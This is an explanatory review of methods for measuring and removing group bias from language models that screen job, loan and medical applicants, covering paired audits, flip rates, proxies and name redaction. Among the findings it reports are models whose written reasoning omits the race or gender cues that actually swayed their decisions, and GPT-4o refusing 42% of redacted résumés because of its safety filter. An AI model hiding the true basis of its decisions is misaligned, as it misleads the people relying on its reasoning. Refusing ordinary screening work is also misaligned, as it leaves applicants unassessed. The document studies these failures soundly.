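# Post-hoc debiasing of large language models: methods, and whether they remove asymmetric bias in decisions

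## What post-hoc debiasing is and what counts as asymmetric bias

Post-hoc debiasing means reducing group bias in a language model after training. Methods can change the text the model reads, the instructions around that text, the numbers the model computes while producing an answer, its parameters, or the answer itself. The need is greatest where a model helps make decisions about people, such as whom to interview, admit, or lend to.

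Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, reproduce one such decision in full. They had Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet screen candidates for an IT job at Meta with more than 200 applications and 20 interview places. One résumé showed about twenty years of IT work, mostly military, and a degree in electrical engineering. The model answered yes when the candidate was named Tamika Williams (she/her) and no when the candidate was named Todd Baker (he/him). In its written reasoning, it raised the same two concerns both times, the government background and the résumé's unpolished format, but it described Williams's skills as "transferable" and concluded that Baker's record "might not put him in the top tier".

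The pair changes race and gender together, so it cannot show which mattered, and the result from a single pair could be due to chance. But in the scenario it comes from, the model accepted Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often than White and male candidates with the same résumés. The decision flipped for 63 résumés, and the reasoning did not mention race or gender for any of them.

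### How a model arrives at yes or no

When a language model processes a résumé, software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a series of layers. Each layer updates every list using information from the lists before it, so the lists at the end of the prompt come to include information about the name, the degree and the job description. These intermediate lists are the model's activations. The weights, billions of numbers set during training, determine how each layer changes them.

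After the last layer, the model assigns a score to every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. When the model must answer only yes or no, only two scores matter much, z_yes and z_no. The odds of yes against no are e^(z_yes − z_no), so if the software always picks the likelier token, the candidate gets the interview whenever z_yes − z_no is above zero. If the model must give its reasoning first, each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next, so a name can affect the verdict by first affecting the reasoning.

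Swapping the name changes the decision only if it moves the margin across zero. A shift of −0.5 flips the decision for a candidate with a margin of 0.2 but not for one with a margin of 3. The gap in decisions therefore depends on both the size of the shift and the number of candidates with margins near zero. Karvonen and Marks found that Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly all candidates under their usual wording for a selective job, with 10 interview places, which left almost no room for two groups to differ. When a gap disappears because nearly everyone gets the same answer, the result is a collapse, which is easy to mistake for fairness. After they loosened the wording to 20 places, the model accepted 39% of candidates.

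### What makes a bias asymmetric

Asymmetric bias is a systematic tendency to favour one group over another in decisions where the relevant facts are the same. Researchers usually test for it with a paired audit, in which the model judges two versions of a case that differ only in a signal of group membership, such as a name. The audit's acceptance gap is the acceptance rate for one group minus the rate for the other, in percentage points. Its flip rate is the share of pairs in which swapping the signal changes the decision in either direction.

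Gao, Jiang and Yan's (2026) large audit, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, shows why both are necessary. They gave fourteen models 24,024 pairs of applicant profiles, identical except for a distinctively White or Black name, and asked for a one-word decision on whether to offer a phone screen. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model in the panel from 2023, decided differently within 1,396 pairs, a flip rate of 5.8%. It accepted only the applicant with the White name in 953 of these pairs and only the applicant with the Black name in 443. The difference of 510 pairs, out of 24,024, is an acceptance gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names. The other 886 flips, 443 in each direction, cancelled out and so don't affect the gap.

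GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had a gap of 0.14 points in the other direction, too small to distinguish from zero. But every model in the panel released since 2024 flipped on at least 547 pairs, so GPT-5.4-mini's answer also differed between the two names in more than 2% of cases. Its flips ran both ways in nearly equal numbers, which is inconsistency without asymmetric bias. An applicant rejected because of such a flip has a fair complaint, but no group loses out on average. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Before a Human Reads the Name* that identical requests to a model can return different outputs, so part of any flip rate may not come from the names.

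The direction of the bias needs to be checked for each model. Gao and colleagues found that every model from 2024 onward either showed no significant racial gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. Correcting for the older pattern would enlarge the gap in those models. Even a correction in the right direction can be too strong and replace the original bias with an opposite one, which is known as overcorrection.

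Whether a tilt towards a historically disadvantaged group should count as bias is open to dispute. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2024), a widely used survey, ties social bias to disparities that "arise from historical and structural power asymmetries". On that reading, a preference for Black applicants is hard to class with a preference for White ones. Gao and colleagues hold instead that a screener which systematically favours either group fails the requirement of equal treatment. The definition of asymmetric bias matches their view as far as measurement goes, since it counts a gap in either direction. Someone who thinks a certain tilt is justified can still use the measurement, but has to state the gap they want and defend it.

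Two other problems are often called bias and should be distinguished from this one. The first is stereotyped text. Gallegos and colleagues distinguish representational harms, such as text that links Muslims with terrorism, from allocational harms, where a group gets fewer opportunities or resources. A single model can show the two to different degrees. Keita and colleagues completed 2,484 anonymised résumés in male and female versions and had five models, each in two recruiter roles, estimate a salary, recommend jobs and write a short rationale. The male version drew the higher average salary in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%. The models recommended managerial posts only slightly more often for the male versions. The rationales described women in warmer and less assertive terms, but editing them would not have changed the salaries. The difference in wording arose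 largely because the models echoed gender-coded adjectives that the researchers had put into the résumés, and these adjectives also account for a good part of the salary gap.

The other is unequal accuracy. The survey gives the example of software that more often fails to recognise African-American English as English, which makes it less accurate for one group without favouring another. A lending model could make twice as many mistakes about one group and still accept both groups at the same rate, if half of those mistakes were refusing good borrowers and half were lending to bad ones.

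It also follows that the direction of a bias depends on both the model and the task. Ten of the thirteen models that Gao and colleagues tested for gender favoured women for the phone screen, while the salary estimates in Keita and colleagues' study all favoured men. The two studies used different models and designs, so their results do not clearly contradict each other. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) comes closer to a controlled comparison because it had five models judge the same hiring, lending and medical triage profiles by rating, by yes-or-no decision and by ranking. The choice of format mattered about as much as the demographic signal.

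### Three targets for a debiaser

"Unbiased" can mean at least three things for a model that makes decisions, and a debiaser has to choose among them.

The same-decision target requires that the answer stay the same when only the group signal changes. Gallegos and colleagues call this invariance. It is a special case of individual fairness, which they also list, the rule that two people's treatment may differ no more than the people themselves differ in ways relevant to the task. Two files that differ only in a name have no relevant differences, so they must be treated the same.

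Under the equal-acceptance target, the share of yes answers should be the same for each group. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines this more generally: a model is fair to groups A and B if the expected score of its responses is equal for both. If a yes scores 1 and a no scores 0, the expected score is the acceptance rate.

Under the equal-error target, the model should make each type of mistake at the same rate in both groups. Among people who would do the job well, the same share of each group should get a yes, and among people who would not, the same share of each group should get a no.

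An invented pool shows how far these can diverge. Suppose 100 people apply from group A, of whom 60 are qualified, and 100 from group B, of whom 40 are. A model that accepts exactly the qualified ones passes the same-decision test, since names play no part, and it passes the equal-error test, since it makes no errors. Its acceptance gap is 20 points. Now force it to accept the best 50 from each group. The acceptance gap is zero, but ten qualified people from A get a no and ten unqualified people from B get a yes, and for those twenty the answer depends on which group they belong to. (With a pool like this one, no useful rule can equalise both acceptance and errors.)

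The same-decision target can also miss bias. Suppose a model ignores names but rejects everyone with a break in employment, and half the qualified people in group B took time out to raise children while nobody qualified in group A did. Swapping the names wouldn't change any decision, but the model would still wrongly reject half the qualified applicants from B. Gallegos and colleagues call this indirect discrimination, meaning unequal treatment that appears neutral but arises from "proxies or other implicit factors". A proxy is a detail that reveals group membership without stating it, such as a college or a style of writing.

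The available data determine which target can be checked. A paired audit is enough for the same-decision target. Both groups in such an audit have identical qualifications by construction, so a model that never flips its decision has no acceptance gap. A model with no gap may still flip, because flips in opposite directions can cancel out, as they did for GPT-5.4-mini. Checking equal acceptance in real use requires the actual pool of applicants and their group membership. Checking equal errors requires knowing who would have succeeded, which is usually the hardest information to get. A lender, for example, learns about repayment only from the people it lent to. Asymmetric bias is closest to a failure of the same-decision target in which the flips mostly favor the same group.

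### Five places to intervene

Someone can intervene on a finished model at five points between the résumé and the decision. The last column of the table gives the stage under which Gallegos and colleagues would classify each one.

| Family | What it changes | Example | Access needed | Stage in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | The case file | Delete names and pronouns | Control of the text sent to the model | Pre-processing |
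| Instructions | The prompt around the file | Tell the model to disregard race and gender | Control of the prompt | Pre-processing |
| Activations | Numbers computed while the model runs | Erase the gender signal between layers | The model's internals while it runs | Pre-processing or intra-processing |
| Weights | Stored parameters | Retrain briefly on matched pairs | The weights, or a vendor's retraining service | In-training |
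| Outputs | Scores or decisions | Move the cut-off for a yes | The answers, often the scores and group labels too | Intra-processing or post-processing |

The activation family covers two techniques, steering and concept erasure. Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations to push behaviour in one direction. Concept erasure changes the activations so that an attribute such as gender can no longer be read from them.

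The survey's four stages match these families only loosely, because they cover the whole life of a model. Its pre-processing stage includes rebalancing the original training data, which is no longer possible once the model exists. The survey also counts methods that project an attribute out of the hidden representations as pre-processing, but methods that adjust attention inside the running model as intra-processing. For someone with a finished model, it is more practical to sort methods by the access they need. Karvonen and Marks could test GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash only by varying the prompt, and applied their internal edit to four open models from Google and Mistral. An employer who rents a closed model is in the same position, and is mostly limited to working with inputs, instructions and outputs.

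Researchers use "post-hoc" in much this sense. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) applies the word to four methods that between them act on instructions, activations, weights and output scores. "Debiased" needs more caution, because Gallegos and colleagues say their survey uses it for whatever a mitigation technique produces, whether or not the technique worked.

### Where the audits and the methods came from

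The paired audit is older than language models. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, published in 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés, randomly assigning each a White-sounding or African-American-sounding name. Résumés with White-sounding names received callbacks 9.65% of the time and those with African-American-sounding names 6.45%, a gap of 3.20 percentage points. About 8.4% of employers favoured the White applicants and 3.5% favoured the African-American ones, and the study formally tested whether those two shares were equal. Audits of models now rely on the same comparison to distinguish bias toward one group from mere inconsistency. Models are easier to audit in one respect, because a model can judge the identical résumé under both names. Bertrand and Mullainathan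 had to send each employer several different résumés, since a recruiter would notice the same one arriving twice.

Debiasing by editing a model's numbers goes back to word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, took a 300-dimensional embedding built from Google News text and compared ten word pairs such as she/he and woman/man. The differences within the pairs pointed largely the same way, which yielded a single gender direction g. For every word that should be gender-neutral, they subtracted the part of its vector w that lay along g, giving w − (w·g)g, and rescaled the result to length one. They then equalised pairs such as grandmother and grandfather, so that "babysit" was equally far from both. Crowd workers judged 19% of the embedding's top 150 she/he analogies to be stereotyped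 before the edit and 6% after it. Scores on standard tests of embedding quality hardly changed.

Three years later, Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, examined the same edited vectors. They trained a classifier on 1,000 of the words with the strongest original gender bias, then used it to predict the original leaning of 4,000 others from the edited vectors alone. It was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 98.3% before the edit. The edit had reduced the chosen measure of bias to zero but left most of the information in place, because removing one direction barely changes most distances between words. For example, "nurse" no longer leans towards "she" but is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver".

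The techniques in both embedding papers are outdated because large language models do not use fixed word vectors, but the problem the papers uncovered remains. *Beyond the Name* (2026) tested 620 résumés in which the declared languages were the same in every version, and found that the remaining prose still revealed the applicant's group at a rate of 0.757. However, the presence of recoverable information does not show that a decision is biased. Gonen and Goldberg showed that a later system could pick up the gender signal again, but did not test whether one would. Whether a model that screens applicants uses the signal depends on how its decisions change when the signal changes.

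## Measuring the gap before changing anything

Debiasing a model starts with measuring which group it favours and by how much. Repeating the same measurement afterwards shows whether the change worked. The result of a paired audit depends on which cases the auditor picks, how the files signal the group and how many pairs the model judges.

### Building the pairs

The test cases should resemble the ones the model will judge in real use, with the same kind of job or loan, documents and instructions. Changing an applicant's name mostly changes the decision in borderline cases, so an audit that uses only borderline cases will find a larger gap than the real pool would show, and one that uses only obvious cases may find none.

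The auditor then chooses the group signal, which can be a direct statement of race or gender, a name, or a proxy such as membership of a student society. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) compared statements with names in an early large audit, *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*. They had a language model write 70 yes-or-no decisions about a person, from granting a mortgage or parole to accepting a returned purchase, in which yes was always the better outcome for that person. Filling in every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups gave 9,450 prompts. Anthropic's Claude 2.0 was more likely to answer yes for women, non-binary people and people who were not White than for White men, and less likely to answer yes for people over 60. When the prompts gave a name instead of stating race and gender, the racial differences shrank, and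 the difference in favour of Black applicants was no longer statistically significant.

An audit that states race outright can therefore exaggerate the gap in a system that receives only names. It could also hide a gap if training has made models careful around explicit labels. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested this by having models assess patients' pain with race and sex either stated or conveyed only by a name. Neither version produced a difference that survived statistical correction across the whole set of models. They also cite an audit by Tonneau and colleagues, with 14.8 million prompts, in which different cues for the same group had only partly overlapping effects, and the size and even the direction of the measured bias varied with the cue. An audit is safest when it uses the signal that real files contain.

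A name used to signal a group also suggests social class, education and citizenship, and if an audit uses only one name per group, an effect of that particular name can be mistaken for an effect of the group. Keita and colleagues used at least 670 different full names for each group in their résumé audit. They also asked models to identify the group behind each résumé. Four models gave the intended answer at least 98.5% of the time for the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions, but only 48% of the time for the Native American versions and 8% for the White ones, mostly because they answered that they could not tell. If a model does not recognise the group a résumé is meant to signal, finding no gap is poor evidence of equal treatment.

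If an audit changes several signals together, it cannot show which of them to fix. On 300 of their résumés, Keita and colleagues varied the name line (name, title and pronouns) separately from the gender-coded adjectives and phrases, so some versions combined a man's name with wording typical of women's résumés, and others did the reverse. For DeepSeek in the role of an ordinary recruiter, the male name line raised the salary estimate by 1.47% and the male wording raised it by 1.03%. For GPT-4o-mini, the male wording also raised it by 1.03%, but the name line had no detectable effect. Deleting names would probably help with DeepSeek but do little for GPT-4o-mini.

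The model should then judge every version in a fresh conversation, under the settings and instructions of the real system. Tamkin and colleagues rewrote their scenarios in six other styles and found bias in the same direction in all of them, but it was larger when the request was emotional and smaller when it was a formal bulleted list. Settings can matter even more, so an audit of one configuration is weak evidence about another. Young and Matthews tested 17 models in 24 configurations, some of which differed only in whether the model reasoned first or in the numerical precision of its weights. The same White male reference patient received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the configuration.

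### Counting the flips

Suppose a lender's model judges 1,000 applications, each once under name A and once under name B, with these results:

| | Yes under name B | No under name B |
|---|---|---|
| Yes under name A | 340 | 40 |
| No under name A | 20 | 600 |

The model accepted 38% of the applications under name A and 36% under name B, a gap of 2 points. Only the 60 flipped pairs, which the model accepted under one name but not the other, contribute to this gap. If the model accepts b pairs only under name A and c pairs only under name B, out of n pairs in total, then the gap is (b − c)/n and the flip rate is (b + c)/n, which here is 6%.

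McNemar's test checks whether the flips lean to one side by more than chance would explain. If the names had no effect, each flipped pair would be equally likely to go either way. The test statistic is (b − c)²/(b + c), here 400/60 or about 6.7. The p-value, which is the probability of a split at least as uneven as 40 to 20 by chance alone, is about 0.01, and researchers usually treat anything below 0.05 as significant. If the flips had split 30 to 30, the gap would be zero and the test would show no significant difference, but the flip rate would still be 6%.

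*HALF* (2025), a set of fairness tests for deployed uses, defines "flip rate" differently. It counts a flip when the model's decision differs from the one it made on a neutral version of the same case, so its figures are not comparable with flip rates between two groups.

There may also be a real gap when the sample shows none. The 95% interval extends about 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n on each side of the measured gap, which is about 1.5 points for 1,000 pairs and a 6% flip rate. The 40–20 result is therefore compatible with a true gap of 0.5 to 3.5 points, and the 30–30 result with a gap of up to 1.5 points in either direction. So 1,000 pairs are too few to show that the gap is below 1 point. Even if the flips split evenly, an interval of ±1 point requires about 2,300 pairs.

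The same arithmetic gives the sample size needed to detect a gap. With a 6% flip rate, an auditor needs about 1,170 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 2 points, and about 4,700 for a gap of 1 point, because halving the gap quadruples the number of pairs needed. Sample size is especially important after debiasing, when the remaining gap should be small. If a method cuts a gap from 4 points to 1, an audit with 1,000 pairs will usually find no significant difference, and the auditor may report that the method removed the bias.

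A better way to support a claim of no bias is to name the largest tolerable gap and check whether the whole interval falls within that limit. Young and Matthews did this and showed that every difference in rated pain between patient groups was smaller than one point on a 0-to-10 scale. In their first study, the intervals for the decision to give a strong opioid were too wide to exclude gaps of about 20 percentage points, and they don't treat that result as evidence of equal treatment.

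Two mistakes make audits look more certain than they are. One is treating related pairs as independent. A thousand pairs made from 50 résumés contain much less information than a thousand pairs each made from a different résumé, which is why Keita and colleagues averaged over all versions of a candidate before running their main tests. The other is running many comparisons and reporting only the striking ones. Young and Matthews made 1,386 comparisons in their second study. Even with no bias, about 69 of these would be expected to fall below p = 0.05 by chance. After correction for multiple comparisons, none was significant.

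### Flips that the name did not cause

Language models usually pick each token at random in proportion to its probability, so a borderline applicant can get a yes on one run and a no on the next. *Instability Floors* (2026) measured how often this happens in a medical agent, a model that works through a patient's case in several steps. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues ran 16 invented cases ten times each, unchanged, and the decisions differed in 8.7% of comparisons between runs. The rate was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled substances, a judgment for which the agent had no criteria. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

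They call this rate the instability floor. Let p_A and p_B be the probabilities that one applicant gets a yes under each name. The expected flip rate is the chance that two single runs, one under each name, disagree, which is p_A(1 − p_B) + p_B(1 − p_A). This equals the average of the two floors, 2p_A(1 − p_A) and 2p_B(1 − p_B), plus (p_A − p_B)². If an applicant has a 50% chance under one name and a 60% chance under the other, the floors are 50% and 48%, and the ten-point gap raises the expected flip rate by one point, from their average of 49% to 50%.

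A flip rate no higher than the floor is therefore weak evidence of fairness. The acceptance gap doesn't have this weakness, because random flips go both ways and tend to cancel, while the ten-point disadvantage remains. But real biases can cancel too. A model that favours women for nursing jobs and men for engineering jobs by the same amount has no overall gap, so the auditor should also calculate the gap for each kind of job.

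Reducing the randomness in a model's answers reduces meaningless flips. When Bellibatlu and colleagues took the majority decision from five runs, their main model's noise floor fell by 39%, although with so few cases the true figure could be anywhere from 18% to 64%. Always picking the most likely token removed all disagreement between runs in three of four models they ran on their own machines, but a model they accessed over the internet still gave inconsistent answers. If the real system decides from a single random run, though, applicants face the full amount of noise, and an audit that averages it away will understate how arbitrary the decisions are.

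Flips can also matter when outcomes are equal across groups. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) examines hiring systems in which a model first summarises each résumé. Changing only the name shifted individual candidates' scores, mostly at the extremes, but the differences between groups vanished. The paper treats these shifts as a harm in their own right, whatever their direction.

### Two other scores

Counting decisions discards information, since a model whose confidence in a yes drops from 90% to 60% still answers yes. Tamkin and colleagues recorded the model's probability of yes, p, as a share of its combined probability of yes and no. They then took the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which equals the margin z_yes − z_no that determines the decision. Their discrimination score for a group is the average difference in log-odds between that group and a baseline, a 60-year-old White man. They estimated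 it with a regression that let the effect vary between scenarios, but subtracting the averages gave nearly the same numbers.

A score of +1 means that a 50% chance of a yes rises to 73%, but a 95% chance rises only to 98%. The score can therefore reveal a bias even when the model accepts nearly everyone and hardly any decisions flip. It can also make a bias that changes no decisions look important. Auditors can calculate the score only if the provider reveals token probabilities. It works best for models that answer without reasoning first. If a model does reason first, the reasoning has usually settled the answer, so the probability of a yes will be close to 0 or 1.

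Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, measured bias across four groups at once. They tested each applicant profile with a White, a Black, an Asian and a Latino name and recorded each decision as 1 or 0. Their BiasScore is the standard deviation of the four decisions, averaged over all profiles and multiplied by 100. A profile with four equal decisions contributes 0, one where a single group is treated differently contributes 43, and one with two groups accepted and two rejected contributes 50, the maximum.

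BiasScore does not show which group a model favors, and it cannot distinguish bias from noise. With only two groups it is half the flip rate, so the lender's model would score 3 whether its flips split 40 to 20 or 30 to 30. Nguyen and Tan avoid the worst misreadings by also reporting the acceptance rate for each race and the change in the overall acceptance rate, which they call Outcome Δ. One of the instructions they tried lowered the BiasScore of Gemma 2B, a small Google model, from 13.54 to 0 in university admissions, but Outcome Δ was −55 points because the model now rejected every applicant.

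### Which way models lean

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) searched for biases without specifying them in advance. They tested seven models from 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 1,336 résumé and job description pairs, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications.

For each task, a helper model read 30 of the files and proposed attributes that might sway a biased reader, such as gender, religion or formal writing. A second helper wrote two versions of each file, one that strengthened the attribute and one that removed or reversed it, and a third discarded attributes whose versions also differed in other ways. The model under test then reasoned about each version and made a decision. Testing began with about 200 files per attribute, and the number doubled at each stage. The pipeline dropped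 attributes that were unlikely to reach significance. It reported an attribute only if McNemar's test found a directional effect after correction for the number of attributes tested, and if the model cited the attribute as a reason in no more than 30% of the pairs where its decision changed between versions. The 30% limit was meant to select biases that a reader of the model's reasoning would miss.

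In six of the seven models, all 22 detected gender biases favoured women, and all 21 detected biases on race, ethnicity or religion favoured the minority group. The seventh, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, had only three such biases, in the same directions. The detected biases, including those on language and tone, had a median size of 3.1 percentage points and a maximum of 6. In one loan application, a janitor with a poor credit score reported an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 called the income implausibly high for a janitor, raised the possibility of fraud and rejected him. When the application described him as African American, the model called the same income strong and approved the loan.

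The counts of 22 and 21 overstate the amount of independent evidence. GPT-4.1's preference for women in hiring, for example, counts three times because three ways of signalling gender each passed the tests. The counts also leave out every bias that a model openly gave as a reason, though someone debiasing a decision needs to know about those too. Some of them were large. In one follow-up test on hiring, good English raised acceptance by 21.5 points, but it did not qualify because the model cited it in 79% of its responses.

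The sizes are less certain than the directions. Arcuschin and colleagues describe them as lower bounds, partly because their strict thresholds exclude borderline results. But strict thresholds also favour estimates that came out high by chance, so the reported sizes may be too large. Only 35 of their 52 confidence intervals exclude zero, but the intervals are too wide because they used a method for two separate samples, which ignores the pairing. In a check on the model Gemma 3 12B, they generated the altered résumés three times. The two gender attributes moved acceptance by 0.2 to 2.4 points in favour of women, and a stated willingness to relocate moved it by 2.2 to 3.1 points.

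The hiring test also used a single software job, so it cannot show whether the preference for women extends to other occupations. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) notes that most earlier audits found a preference for women, but that ChatGPT reproduced the masculine framing of job advertisements in male-dominated fields. The paper suggests that the direction of the bias may depend on how the task is worded.

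Still, the overall pattern agrees with the hiring audits by Gao and colleagues and by Karvonen and Marks, and with results for Claude 2.0 as early as 2023. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overshot, but they have no direct evidence for this. There are clear exceptions. Nguyen and Tan found that Gemma 2B admitted White applicants about 15 points more often than Black ones, and that Llama 3.2 3B hired Asian applicants over 25 points more often than White ones. In Keita and colleagues' study, salary estimates favoured men. On pain treatment, Young and Matthews found almost no differences, and the few that survived correction within a single model favoured Black patients.

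### One candidate at a time or two side by side

A model can screen each applicant alone or choose between applicants, and the two formats can produce very different gaps. In the peer-reviewed paper *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 models a job description and two CVs for the same profession, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and asked which candidate was better qualified. Rozado presented each pair twice, swapping the names, so differences between the CVs could not explain a preference for either gender. Over 30,690 valid decisions in 70 professions, the models chose the woman 56.9% of the time, and every model chose the woman more often than the man. When Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" and alternated which gender got which label, the preference disappeared.

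The same models then rated the same CVs one at a time, from 1 to 10. Women's average rating was only 0.09 standard deviations higher, and no single model's difference was significant after correction. The gap was probably smaller than in the forced choices because the CVs in each pair were of similar quality. A slight lean is enough to decide a choice between near-equals, whereas a rating scale allows a tie. But if an employer interviews everyone rated 8 or higher, a small difference in ratings could still produce a gap in who gets interviewed if many candidates score just below 8.

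Side-by-side choices are also sensitive to order. The models picked the candidate listed first in 63.5% of cases, a much stronger preference than the one for women. Swapping the names keeps this from distorting the gender comparison, but it can also conceal a bias. A model that always chose the first candidate would pick women exactly half the time and appear to treat the genders equally.

*Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026) extended the test to 24 kinds of decision. It is a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank that campaigns on such questions, but the prompts and individual decisions are public, and the main result matches the peer-reviewed paper. When being chosen was a benefit, such as a promotion or a mortgage, 20 models chose the woman 56.4% of the time if the file stated gender and 54.1% if it gave only a name. When being chosen was a harm,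 such as a layoff or an eviction, they chose the man 51.3% of the time. If the models simply favoured women, they should have picked men for layoffs about as often as they picked women for promotions. Differences by ethnicity were very small in the beneficial decisions and not significant in the harmful ones.

An audit should therefore use the format of the real system. If a company uses a model to rank finalists against one another, testing it on single CVs could miss most of the bias. If the model screens applicants one at a time, a side-by-side test could lead to a correction much larger than the actual gap.

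### Why stereotype benchmarks are weak evidence

Much of the research on debiasing measures success with stereotype benchmarks, which are quicker to run than an audit. StereoSet (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2021) compares the probabilities a model assigns to a stereotyped continuation of a text, one that contradicts the stereotype and a meaningless one. An ideal model gives the stereotyped version a higher probability than its opposite exactly half the time. BBQ (Parrish and colleagues, 2022) consists of short stories about two people, each followed by a question, such as which of them was bad at maths. The stories come in versions with and without the answer. The model should reply that the answer is unknown when the story doesn't contain it, and otherwise give the answer in the story even when it contradicts a stereotype.

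Neither test involves accepting or rejecting anyone, so no formula converts their scores into an acceptance gap. BBQ rewards a model for declining to judge when information is missing, but a model that screens applicants has to answer yes or no, often from incomplete files. A model's decisions can also go against stereotypes. In Rozado's peer-reviewed experiment, the models favoured women in all 70 professions, and more strongly in professions where more women work (a correlation of 0.48). That variation between professions follows a stereotype, but removing it would leave the general preference for women in place.

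Some studies have compared the two kinds of test directly. Keita and colleagues cite Sorokovikova and colleagues (2025), who found negligible bias in models' benchmark answers but pronounced bias in their advice on salary negotiation. They also cite Bai and colleagues (2025), who found that models that pass explicit bias tests still show stereotyped preferences when they compare two candidates. Blodgett and colleagues (2021) also found problems within four benchmarks, including StereoSet, which relied on unstated assumptions about what counts as a stereotype and how a model should respond to it. A method that improves a StereoSet or BBQ score may well make a model's text less stereotyped, but its effect on decisions is unknown until someone audits them.

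## Removing group information from the input

Blinding means taking group information out of a file before the model reads it. Software can delete names, pronouns, photographs and dates, or replace them with neutral placeholders. A second model can instead rewrite the whole file in neutral prose. The practice comes from human recruitment. *Beyond the Name* notes that public-sector employers routinely redact names, gender and nationality. Blinding also suits a rented model, because the user only needs to control the text.

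### What deletion guarantees

A model's answer depends on the text it receives and, if it samples tokens, on chance. Two files that become identical after redaction therefore have the same probability of a yes. A deleted name cannot affect the decision, whichever group it would have helped. Redaction doesn't require knowing the direction of the bias, and it has no correction strength that could be set too high.

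The guarantee covers only what the software deletes. In the Tamika Williams résumé that Karvonen and Marks gave to Claude 4 Sonnet, the name also appeared in the email address. References, links to personal pages and file names can also reveal it. The software may also detect some groups' names less reliably than others. Suppose a filter catches 99% of English names but only 90% of Vietnamese ones. One in ten Vietnamese applicants then reaches the model with a name attached, while nearly everyone else has a placeholder.

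Dates are harder to handle than names. A graduation year reveals age, but an employer needs to know how long someone held a job. Replacing "2004–2012" with "eight years" keeps the length of the job, although a long total still suggests an older applicant.

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* tested name deletion on 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o, scored each résumé from 1 to 10 under twelve male and twelve female first names with the same surname. Résumés with female names scored 0.16 points higher on average, and the preference was significant in four of the five models. The researchers then ran the résumés through OpenAI's Privacy Filter, an open-source program that finds personal details, and replaced each name with a placeholder. The filter found every name, and the preference for women almost disappeared.

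That result was almost certain in advance, because only the name differed within each pair and deleting it left two identical files. The experiment shows that the filter works on Japanese names, but it does not show that the model would treat real men's and women's résumés equally, since these also differ in wording and career history. A name-swap audit is therefore useless for checking a blinded system, because it will find no gap beyond random noise, however biased the model is about the information that remains.

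GPT-4o also unexpectedly refused to answer 42% of the time when the files contained the placeholder, because the placeholder clashed with its content safety filter. An employer who added this redaction step without testing it would have had no assessment for a large share of applicants. A plainer placeholder, such as "the applicant", might avoid the clash, but it would need its own test.

### Proxies in a blinded file

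Karvonen and Marks tested how much bias can remain after names are removed. They added one line to anonymised IT résumés, describing the candidate as an active member of a college's "Alumni Tech Network". The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or predominantly White (Georgetown or Emory). They chose colleges of broadly comparable standing from the same two cities, Washington and Atlanta. Four open models then decided whether to interview each candidate for a job at Meta, under four different instructions not to discriminate.

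The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges in all sixteen combinations of model and instruction, by 1.3 to 13.1 percentage points. The table averages these gaps over the four instructions and compares them with the gaps for the same job and instructions when names signalled race. All gaps are in percentage points, and a positive gap means the model favoured Black candidates or those from the historically Black colleges.

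| Model | Gap with names | Gap with colleges only | Lowest and highest college gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 | 2.3 | 1.3 to 3.5 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 | 2.6 | 1.4 to 3.7 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 | 7.6 | 5.4 to 10.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 | 7.6 | 4.5 to 13.1 |

One line about a college produced at least about two thirds of the gap that names had produced. The comparison is rough because Mistral accepted far more candidates in the college test than in the name test, which changes how many were close to the cut-off. The sixteen results are also not independent, because they all come from the same set of just over a hundred résumés.

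Karvonen and Marks caution that a college can suggest prestige, region and academic focus as well as race, and a model might simply rate one alumni network above another. Their best evidence that race was involved is that the college gap shrank when they edited the models' activations using race signals from a separate dataset. If Howard and Georgetown graduates are equally good at the job, though, a 7.6-point gap between them is a problem for an employer whether it comes from race or from some other association with the colleges.

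Other details can have similar effects. *When it comes to jobs, AI does not like parents*, in the University of Melbourne's Pursuit, describes a test in which ChatGPT ranked parents lower in every occupation. Women's résumés are more likely to contain gaps for parental leave, so a model could still disadvantage women without being given an applicant's gender.

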